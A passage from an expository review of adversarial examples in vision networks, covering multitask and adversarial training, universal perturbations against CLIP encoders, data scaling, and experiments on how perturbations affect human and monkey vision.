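*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found the same weakness in networks that process images for robots. It reports that the most accurate networks, which were trained only for accuracy, had no resistance to attack.

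### Learning several tasks at once

Networks may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks because training on one narrow task lets them rely on a few convenient patterns. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, using networks that share most of their layers between tasks and have a separate output branch for each.

They began with a theoretical argument. An attacker who wants to disrupt $M$ tasks at once has to raise the average of their losses. The gradient of that average is the average of the tasks' gradients, which partly cancel if they point in different directions. If the gradients are equally large and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the theorem makes the vulnerability proportional to

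$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

With ten unrelated tasks, vulnerability is 32% of its level with one task. If the ten tasks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 74%, and adding more tasks with the same correlation cannot bring it below 71%.

This result depends more on the attacker's goal than on what the network learned. Mao and colleagues confirmed this on a trained segmentation network by varying how many of its output pixels the attacker had to disrupt. The gradient shrank as that number grew, although the network stayed the same.

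A fairer way to test the training task is to attack only one of the tasks. The table gives results for the same segmentation architecture on Cityscapes, where the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, relative to their combined area, averaged over the classes. Houdini is an attack that targets this score directly.

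| Training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Houdini, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 48.58 | 10.15 | 5.04 |
| Segmentation with an added task | 49.61 | 11.22 | 6.24 |
| Segmentation only, adversarial training | 41.95 | – | 17.05 |
| Segmentation and depth, adversarial training | 43.27 | 21.96 | 19.45 |

Adding a task raised the score under the Houdini attack by 1.2 points, while changing the loss raised it by 12. Networks trained in the ordinary way lost more than three-quarters of their score under either of the two attacks, with or without the extra task.

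Mao and colleagues also used photographs of rooms to train networks on 110 pairings of a main task with an auxiliary one. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the pairings, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10%. Some pairings made performance worse. When a network that estimated distances also learned to predict how a scene would look under different lighting, its error under attack grew by 17%.

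Mao and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. The evidence supports this, but the effect is small. Each extra task also rewarded only accuracy, so these experiments changed which patterns were useful without penalizing reliance on fragile ones.

### Captions in place of labels

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, replaces fixed classes with text from the web. It trains two networks together, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embedding of a photograph similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. For photograph $j$ in a batch, with similarity $s_{jk}$ to caption $k$, the loss is

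$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that training also adjusts. A matching term does the same for each caption. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the 1,000 classes. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest, so it doesn't need ImageNet's labels.

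Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations that push each photograph's embedding away from its original value. They used up to 64 CLIP image encoders, and at each step favoured the ones that the unfinished perturbation disrupted least. They then tested the perturbations on nine other encoders. The perturbations could change pixel values by up to 12 levels, slightly more than the 10 usual for ImageNet classifiers.

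Their success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the pattern removes. At a rate of 63.4%, for example, an encoder that was right on 70% of photographs would be right on about 26%. The table gives percentages averaged over the nine encoders and includes patterns that other researchers had computed on ordinary image classifiers.

| Source of the pattern | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
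|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet classifier | 27.0 | 42.0 |
| Several classifiers together | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| One CLIP encoder | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| Choice of 16 CLIP encoders | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| Choice of 32 CLIP encoders | 62.8 | 73.6 |
| Choice of 64 CLIP encoders | 63.4 | 75.6 |

The ImageNet column is the better guide to ordinary photographs because the eight datasets include the small CIFAR images, on which the strongest pattern removed 88% to 98% of the accuracy. In a test of choosing the right caption for a photograph, the same pattern cut the encoder's rate of correct first choices by 71.8%.

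A large, shared vulnerability therefore remains without ImageNet's labels, which is strong evidence against the narrow version of the mismatch explanation. Huang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to compute their patterns, but they report that other photographs worked as well. The evidence doesn't rule out the broad version, because the CLIP loss rewards only correct matching.

The patterns from ordinary classifiers did about as much damage as the one from a single CLIP encoder. This comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues used other researchers' ready-made classifier patterns. Still, the two training methods must share some vulnerable directions. Li and colleagues had found that image-specific perturbations transfer poorly between training methods, though a simpler attack on the network's output transferred much better. Huang and colleagues also used the simpler type of attack,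 which may explain part of the difference.

The change in supervision did alter how the patterns look. Many resemble buildings mixed with fragments of nonsensical text, even though the attack had no target class. Encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that resemble those images. The training data therefore shapes the perturbation, which would be surprising if the perturbation exploited only defects of the optimiser. But the encoder doesn't respond to what a person sees in the pattern. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP encoders matched some of the building-like patterns with unrelated ideas, including cheese.

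### More data and larger networks

A larger training set leaves fewer gaps between the photographs, so it might remove blind spots even if the loss stays the same. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often each network's answer changed from correct to wrong after a visible change to the picture, such as a semi-transparent mask, a pasted-in foreign object, or blur. None of these changes is a small perturbation designed to fool the network.

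With $x$ the number of training images, the average failure rate in per cent followed

$$55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x.$$

Over the whole range of the study, this line falls from about 36% to 23%. It wouldn't reach zero until the training set held roughly $4 \times 10^{17}$ images. A tenfold increase in parameters came with a larger drop, 13.4 percentage points. But networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, and neither figure separates the two influences.

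The type of supervision mattered less. The average failure rate was 34.3% for supervised networks, 28.4% for self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels, and 27.9% for contrastive ones such as CLIP. The groups also differ in size, architecture and data, and some self-supervised networks needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels to classify images. DINOv2-G, a self-supervised model trained on carefully selected images, was the best network overall. It failed 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than models trained on roughly 155 times as much data.

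Resistance to masks and blur doesn't guarantee resistance to optimised perturbations. Huang and colleagues found that large encoders trained on large datasets were among the hardest to fool, which fits the trend in Zimmerli and colleagues' data. But the universal perturbations still worked on a varied set of CLIP encoders, including some of the largest. Using larger encoders and datasets seems to reduce the vulnerability without removing it.

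### Putting stability into the loss

Adversarial training changes the objective itself. Standard training lowers the average loss on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the norm bound:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

A pattern that predicts the label is now useful only if the attacker can't reverse it.

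Researchers usually test robust ImageNet classifiers with AutoAttack, the strong combination of attacks mentioned earlier, and allow pixel changes of up to 4 levels. In 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed a record robust accuracy of 38.61%, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.60% for a different transformer.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, classifies 62.12% of photographs correctly under the strongest attack in the test. The network is a version of Swin-L, a large transformer. It classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly, so about four-fifths of its correct answers stay correct under attack. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024 when Bunzel wrote, so unlisted work may have done better.

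In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), several RobustBench classifiers tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. Robust networks still do far better than standard ones, which often fail under changes of 2 levels.

Within the 4-level bound, the vulnerability changes but does not disappear. Among the changes researchers have tried, a different loss has had a much larger effect than different labels or a different task.

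### The cost in accuracy

Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

This is what the mismatch explanation predicts, but the average is an imprecise measure of how much fragile evidence contributes to accuracy. For some standard networks, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training methods, although better methods now exist, so the average understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. But some of that loss may occur because adversarial training is hard to do well. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) describes changes to ViT-B's training that raised its ordinary accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its robust accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62%,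 so the earlier method had been losing ordinary accuracy without gaining robustness.

Network size matters too. In the robot-learning experiments, larger networks became more accurate under adversarial training, and the paper suggests that still larger transformers might close the gap entirely. If that happened on ImageNet, it would be strong evidence against the claim that accurate classifiers have to be fragile. It hasn't happened yet. In Bunzel's comparison, the average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, still well below that of the best standard networks.

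Very weak adversarial training sometimes doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) limited the image changes to half a brightness level and found that this training improved the ordinary accuracy of transformers and of MLP-Mixers, another design that works on image patches, but lowered that of convolutional networks. The gain for transformers isn't surprising, since changes smaller than one level can't be evidence about the scene. The drop for convolutional networks suggests that even harmless constraints can make training harder.

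### Why a successful defence fits both explanations

The two-pixel classifier shows why the success of adversarial training can't settle the dispute. Its score is $x_1 + 10x_2$, and the attacker may now change each pixel by 0.2.

Suppose the second pixel is a real but fragile clue, averaging $+0.1$ for dogs and $-0.1$ for cats. The attacker can reverse it, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero, and accuracy on ordinary images falls from 92% to 84%. Now suppose the second pixel is 0 in every real photograph, so its weight is a blind spot. The attacked images contain nonzero values there, and the old weight causes errors on them. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight to zero again, but the classifier loses no accuracy on ordinary images.

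The defence works whether the vulnerability comes from arbitrary errors in the gaps between real photographs or from reliance on predictive patterns that are easy to reverse. It corrects the errors by supplying examples from those gaps, and it penalises reliance on the patterns. Only the loss of accuracy distinguishes the two cases, and in real networks that loss also depends on network size, data and the quality of the training. Training against universal perturbations gives some further evidence, because the network has to resist a much more limited attack.

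### Training against universal perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had little success in training a network against a fixed stock of universal perturbations. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead let the pattern change along with the network. They solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i),$$

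where every photograph receives the same $\delta$. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Add the current pattern to all the photographs and adjust the network to classify them correctly.
2. Adjust the pattern to raise the new network's average loss.
3. Project the pattern back inside the norm bound and keep it for the next batch.

This takes only about twice as long as standard training. The table gives percentage accuracy without an attack and under a freshly computed universal perturbation.

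| Network and bound | Training | No attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Adversarial, image-specific PGD | 87.25 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Adversarial, universal | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet AlexNet, 10 levels | Standard | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet AlexNet, 10 levels | Adversarial, universal | 49.5 | 42.0 |

The method also worked on a deeper network, raising ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet photographs under universal attack from 7.23% with standard training to 74.43%. These figures might fall under a better attack, because researchers have improved universal attacks considerably since 2020. Still, the weakness is much easier to repair than the 2016 experiment suggested. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that earlier defences failed because the networks overfitted to patterns that didn't change during training.

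Mummadi and colleagues chose a middle course between one pattern for all photographs and one pattern for each. They divide every batch into groups and compute a single perturbation for each group. The larger the group, the closer this comes to a universal perturbation. They then measured the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of images:

| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Perturbation needed (levels) |
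|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.25 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, no accuracy lost | about 93 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, stronger | about 90 | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, standard | 77.57 | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, shared, no accuracy lost | about 78 | 15.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, shared, stronger | 72.74 | 25.6 |

On the ImageNet subset, the network could be made to tolerate nearly twice the perturbation without losing accuracy. That part of the vulnerability therefore wasn't improving benchmark accuracy, as the blind-spot explanation predicts. Tripling the tolerance lowered accuracy by about five points, which fits the mismatch explanation better. The division between the two explanations is approximate, because the defended networks received 30 extra passes of training, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

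The small drop in accuracy from making a classifier resist universal perturbations is also consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that these perturbations carry little information about real labels. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 8.0 for image-specific adversarial training. But a small drop alone doesn't show that the patterns are uninformative. An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each photograph can also use the same one for all of them, so image-specific training requires at least as much stability. We would expect it to reduce accuracy more whatever the patterns contain.

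### What still fools a robust network

Perturbations of robust networks look different from those of standard networks, but descriptions of them seem to conflict. Shafahi and colleagues found that universal perturbations of the defended AlexNet had little geometric structure, while those of the standard AlexNet had clear shapes. Mummadi and colleagues found that universal perturbations of their defended segmentation network were plainly visible and showed parts of the street scene that the attacker wanted.

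The difference probably comes from the size of the perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues kept the pattern within 10 levels, where few attacks worked against the defended network. Mummadi and colleagues enlarged the pattern until the attack succeeded. They needed about 112 levels to make their defended network output the chosen street, compared with 20 for the standard network. At 112 levels, the perturbation dominates the original image, and a person can see why the network gives the wrong answer.

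On the ImageNet subset, Mummadi and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations made standard networks give mostly the same few wrong labels. After adversarial training had made the network robust, the wrong answers were spread over many more classes. We would expect this, because the network was trained against patterns that raise one class's score on almost any photograph.

Resistance to universal perturbations doesn't fully carry over to image-specific ones. The table compares two defended Cityscapes networks with similar accuracy on unperturbed images. It lists the perturbation size, in levels, at which a targeted attack made each network predict the attacker's chosen scene for 95% of pixels.

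| Adversarial training | Image-specific attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| A perturbation for each photograph | 11 | 62.5 |
| A perturbation shared by five photographs | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Mummadi and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of perturbation can change. An image-specific perturbation can add traces of the target scene, but it can also erase edges already in the photograph. A universal perturbation can't erase edges whose positions vary between photographs, so it has to add structure. Training against universal perturbations therefore protects the network mainly against added structure.

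Other kinds of change expose the same limit. Huang and colleagues report that adversarially trained CLIP encoders weren't robust to perturbations under other norms or to visible patches. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks handled new arrangements of the masks, but not new colours.

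## Comparison with human and monkey vision

Adversarially trained networks still learn from ImageNet's photographs and labels, so they can't show how a system built for real vision, like that of people and monkeys, would respond to perturbations. According to the mismatch explanation, such a system shouldn't rely on the faint patterns that attacks exploit. Researchers have tested this by showing adversarial images to people and by recording activity in a monkey's brain.

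### What vision is for

Animals use their eyes mainly to act. They judge how far away a branch is, follow a moving insect, and recognise an object after it has turned or gone behind something. Monkeys do this without naming anything. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note that people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world through several senses at once, while standard training sets consist of still pictures chosen by photographers.

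The ImageNet test measures very little of this. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cup gets full marks even if it cannot estimate how far away the cup is or where someone could grasp it. The test also never presents the same cup a moment later, so it doesn't penalise a classifier whose answer changes when the scene has barely changed.

An animal's visual input is continuous and changes slightly all the time, so the animal has a reason to develop stable perception. But this may not protect it from adversarial attacks, because the small changes between one glimpse and the next aren't designed to cause mistakes and might miss the adversarial directions as reliably as random noise does.

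Eyes and brains are also built differently from image classifiers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, and that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, while the networks they studied have no feedback. A pattern that requires sharp vision at the edge of an image can't affect a person. Human resistance to an attack therefore wouldn't prove that the resistance comes from what human vision evolved to do.

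### Brief exposures

Nobody can compute gradients for a person, so Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks transfer to people. They computed each image's perturbation against ten convolutional ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a series of high-contrast masks, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, which makes small effects easier to measure. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections.

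The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice them. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down, which preserved its size and texture, before adding it to the photograph. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

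People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who appear to report the same data, give the difference as 4 to 9 percentage points.

A perturbation could cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" by 40 levels and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs. Spoiling the picture wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other, so this is better evidence that the perturbations carried information about the class.

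Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbations may have hidden parts of the image that people needed, and this may still explain some of the errors in the main test. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones.

### Small effects without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) describe the task in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for Google DeepMind. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of a vase, with one copy perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They then chose the more cat-like copy. Neither copy looks like a cat, and participants typically reported that their choice felt arbitrary.

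But their choices weren't quite arbitrary. The 389 participants in this experiment chose the image perturbed toward the named class 52% of the time when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If we assume that an observer either detects the signal or guesses, people detected it on about 4% of trials and the network on 71%.

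The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at 16 levels, people made relatively few errors when classifying a single perturbed image.

A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain the result. Participants who saw the same pair tended to choose one copy when asked which was more like a cat and the other when asked which was more like a truck. In another experiment, participants preferred the perturbed image to a copy with the same perturbation flipped left to right.

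This is hard to reconcile with the pure blind-spot explanation. If the perturbations exploited only errors in the networks, they should look no more like a cat than like a truck to a brain that is built and trained differently. But the researchers computed the perturbations against a group of networks, which favours patterns that the networks share. Nakkiran's method instead isolated defects of a single network. The human results therefore suggest that the shared part of a perturbation contains real information about classes, but they don't show how much an ordinary attack depends on that part.

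The information that people detected may also be partly familiar to human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a transformer that had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. When people compared the two models' adversarial images directly, they judged those made with the transformer to be more like the target class. The transformer had a higher shape bias (46.9% versus 41.7%), and its perturbations followed edges more closely. People's choices correlated weakly with the strength of those edges, so people may have been responding partly to slight changes in outline.

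The controls matter because people can guess the label a network will give an image without seeing the image as the network does. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often anticipate a network's labels for adversarial images, including images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With controls for the choice of images and the available answers, agreement fell to near chance.

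### Changing what people see

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks can have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of up to 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 20 brightness levels per pixel value. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

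Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a perturbation length of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The disruption doesn't seem to be due to brief exposure, because it was much the same for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

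The direction of the change clearly mattered. Random noise of the same magnitude doesn't stop people recognising the object, and blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same limit on magnitude, didn't lead people to choose that category.

Standard and robust networks learn from the same photographs, but people are vulnerable mainly to perturbations generated from the robust ones. This supports the mismatch explanation's claim about biological vision. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile evidence, and people seem to give that evidence little weight when they name an object. The match wasn't exact, since disrupting people as much as another copy of the robust network took perturbations about twice as large.

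One objection is that the perturbations may have changed what the pictures show. If an attack draws a faint but recognisable dog over a frog, "dog" is a reasonable answer. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that with perturbations longer than about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in an object of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues pushed standard networks toward a chosen class with perturbations a tenth as long as those Gaziv and colleagues used. The effect on people is real, but it therefore isn't a close counterpart of the changes that fool an ordinary classifier.

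These figures may still underestimate how vulnerable people are. Gaziv and colleagues had to use a network as a stand-in for the human visual system, so they may have missed smaller perturbations that would work on people.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers can get closer to a direct attack on biological vision by recording from neurons. Guo and colleagues studied the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. It corresponds loosely to the last layer of a network before the logits. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey, using the following procedure:

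1. Build a model of the recording sites from an adversarially trained network.
2. Use PGD on the model to find the perturbation of each photograph that should change the firing rate at a chosen site the most.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each and record the responses.
4. Retrain the model on the recordings, and repeat with new photographs the next day.

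After six days, they measured the sensitivity of site $i$ as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the site's firing rate and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that rate over ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changed the response by as much as responses typically vary between photographs. The same formula applies to the units of a network.

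The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity is probably higher than measured, because the researchers could compute gradients directly for the networks but had to use a model of the monkey's neurons. Their attacks were also still improving as they collected more data.

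Perturbations with an average length of about 4 raised an individual site's response to its least preferred kind of image above its usual response to its most preferred kind. At a length of 10, the average response to the perturbed images was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred images.

The table puts the main results on a common scale by giving the average change per pixel value, or the maximum change where the researchers set an $\ell_\infty$ bound.

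| Experiment | Change (levels) | Exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, people comparing two images | 0.7 | 100 ms | 51% correct on whether the images differ (chance 50%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, people | up to 2 | unlimited | 52% choose the image perturbed toward the named class |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey neurons | about 2.6 | 100 ms | Response to the least preferred images exceeds the usual response to the most preferred |
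| Gaziv and colleagues, people | about 20 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers leave the original category |
| Elsayed and colleagues, people | 32 | 63–71 ms | More errors than with flipped perturbations |

Changes of two or three levels can greatly alter a neuron's response but hardly affect people's choices. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects errors across groups of neurons or at a later stage.

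In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox if the brain represents categories across many neurons. If a decision depended on the average response of 1,000 neurons, an attack that raised only one neuron's response by ten standard deviations would move the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

This explains how a neuron can be fragile while the animal's decision stays the same. It doesn't show that the decision is robust, because an attacker could change the average by shifting many neurons slightly in the same direction. The weak-feature example worked this way, and a standard ResNet-50 is easy to fool even though its last layer spreads the evidence over 2,048 units. Lonnqvist and colleagues also assume that the perturbations didn't fool the monkey, but Guo and colleagues didn't test what it recognised.

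Monkeys' decisions can change too, at least when the perturbations are larger. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used a network fitted to face-selective neurons to alter images toward a chosen category. The changes influenced both monkeys and people as predicted. Guo and colleagues report that the perturbations had lengths between 21 and 43 and were clearly visible.

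### Images that only the network treats as the same

Adversarial perturbations make a network treat two images as different when people see the same object in both. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite failure in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The result is a model metamer, an image that every later stage of the network treats as equivalent to the photograph.

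People sorted these images into 16 categories. They recognised most of the metamers made from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance on metamers made from the last stages of all ten standard networks in the main tests, although the networks still classified these metamers the same way as the originals.

Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which train without labels. People recognised some of these networks' intermediate-stage metamers more easily than those of comparable supervised networks, but were again near chance on metamers from the final stages. ImageNet's labels therefore can't be the main cause of this difference from human vision. The result is weaker evidence about whether the goal of real vision matters, because the self-supervised networks also learned only from still photographs.

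Reducing the networks' reliance on texture didn't help people recognise the metamers. Adversarial training did help, but people still failed to recognise many of the late-stage metamers. Among adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more robust ones weren't significantly more recognisable. These results suggest that networks have two partly separate problems, ignoring differences that people notice and reacting to differences that people don't notice.

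Some metamers are unavoidable, because a late stage represents an image with far fewer numbers than the image contains. Different images must therefore share nearly the same activations, and the human visual system presumably has metamers too. The more informative finding is that other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, even though they had learned to recognise similar objects. This suggests that each network is insensitive to different things for reasons specific to that network, as the blind-spot explanation predicts. But the metamers began as noise and often still looked like noise, so they are only indirect evidence about small changes to photographs.

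### Explaining the difference in size

The human experiments suggest that some perturbations carry real information about classes, but they don't explain why networks are so much more sensitive to them than people are. People might detect the same faint evidence as a network but usually overrule it because the object's outline is much stronger evidence, which would fit the mismatch explanation. Alternatively, the network might respond too strongly to an informative pattern, as a bird detector might to a very faint bird's head, and that would be a defect.

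The existence of human adversarial examples doesn't favour either account. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier making mistakes under random noise is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. People make such mistakes, so the argument applies to them too. It doesn't imply that people and networks should be vulnerable to the same perturbations, so the overlap in which perturbations affect them is more informative than human vulnerability alone.

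Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons why people are less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than image classifiers are. People learn from richer data and use vision for many purposes. Standard networks represent depth and separate objects only implicitly, if at all. The brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages or sideways within a stage. Of these differences, only the use of vision for many purposes directly concerns the training objective.

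They cite Mao and colleagues' multitask experiments in support of that possibility, but the gain was small when the attack targeted a single task. Learning more such tasks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though nobody knows how much a full range of visual goals would contribute. Comparing people with networks can't settle the question, because they differ in data and structure as well as goals.

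### Universal perturbations and people

No published study appears to have tested whether universal perturbations change what people report seeing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their patterns as almost imperceptible, and *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) limits its patterns using thresholds for the smallest change a person can notice. Both concern whether a person can see the pattern, not whether it makes a dog look slightly more like a bird.

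Park and colleagues call universal perturbations more "human-aligned" than image-specific ones. Their evidence comes from magnified patterns and tests on networks, which doesn't establish that people respond to the patterns at their normal strength.

The existing experiments on people don't fill this gap, because they used perturbations computed for individual images. In Elsayed and colleagues' study, turning the perturbation upside down reduced people's errors, so its effect depended partly on how it lined up with the photograph. A universal perturbation can't follow the edges of every photograph, so it might affect people less. But if it contains a faint bird's head, it might influence them more than a pattern with no recognisable parts would.

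## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A network that labels an image "bird" because it contains a faint bird's head is wrong by human standards, but it may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Part of the disagreement about adversarial examples comes from people using "bug" to mean either a mistake by human standards or a failure to do what training rewarded.

### Two meanings of "bug"

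"Bug" can mean a fault in the network or in its objective. A network is faulty, given its objective, if another network of the same size could classify new photographs just as accurately and be less vulnerable. If the objective is at fault, even the most accurate possible network would make the mistake, because benchmark accuracy leaves out something people care about.

The mismatch and blind-spot explanations differ only on whether the network itself is faulty. If the vulnerability comes from blind spots, there is an equally accurate and more robust network that training failed to find. If it comes from a mismatch, a more robust network will be less accurate because it has to give up useful evidence. The training objective can be at fault under either explanation, because people want answers that don't change when the image looks the same, and standard training doesn't test for this, whether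 it rewards fragile patterns or only permits errors.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon" because, for supervised learning, a non-robust feature can be as important as a robust one. In their reply to Nakkiran, they accept that some adversarial examples come from errors in the network. They argue that fixing those errors would still leave the examples that exploit predictive features.

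An experiment in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a bee with 55% confidence. After the researchers pasted a traffic light into the picture, the network classified it as a fly with 97% confidence. They call their method a way to find bugs, meaning misleading associations that a network has learned between features and classes. But if coloured circles were common in the training photographs of flies, the network was meeting its objective, and the fault was in the objective or the data.

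High accuracy doesn't rule out a fault in the network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers the possible cases, assuming a ground truth fixes the correct labels. If the data cover the whole domain, a classifier with the best possible accuracy has no adversarial examples. If the data cover only part of the domain, even that classifier can have them, because its answers elsewhere don't affect its accuracy. A less accurate classifier may also have none.

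A small network may need overlapping features to be accurate, so vulnerability caused by superposition could count as a defect in a large network but not in a small one.

The cause of adversarial vulnerability matters only when someone tries to repair the system, and doesn't change the danger to a system already in use. If a pattern changes the classifier's answer on 80% of photographs, an attacker can exploit it whether or not the pattern predicts real labels.

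### Patterns created by the processing

A pattern can predict labels and still be partly a product of the network. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. The shift misleads a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate speeds.

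Buckner's closest comparison with neural networks is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding together many smooth waves can approximate a signal with a sudden jump, but the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. The overshoot correctly shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes.

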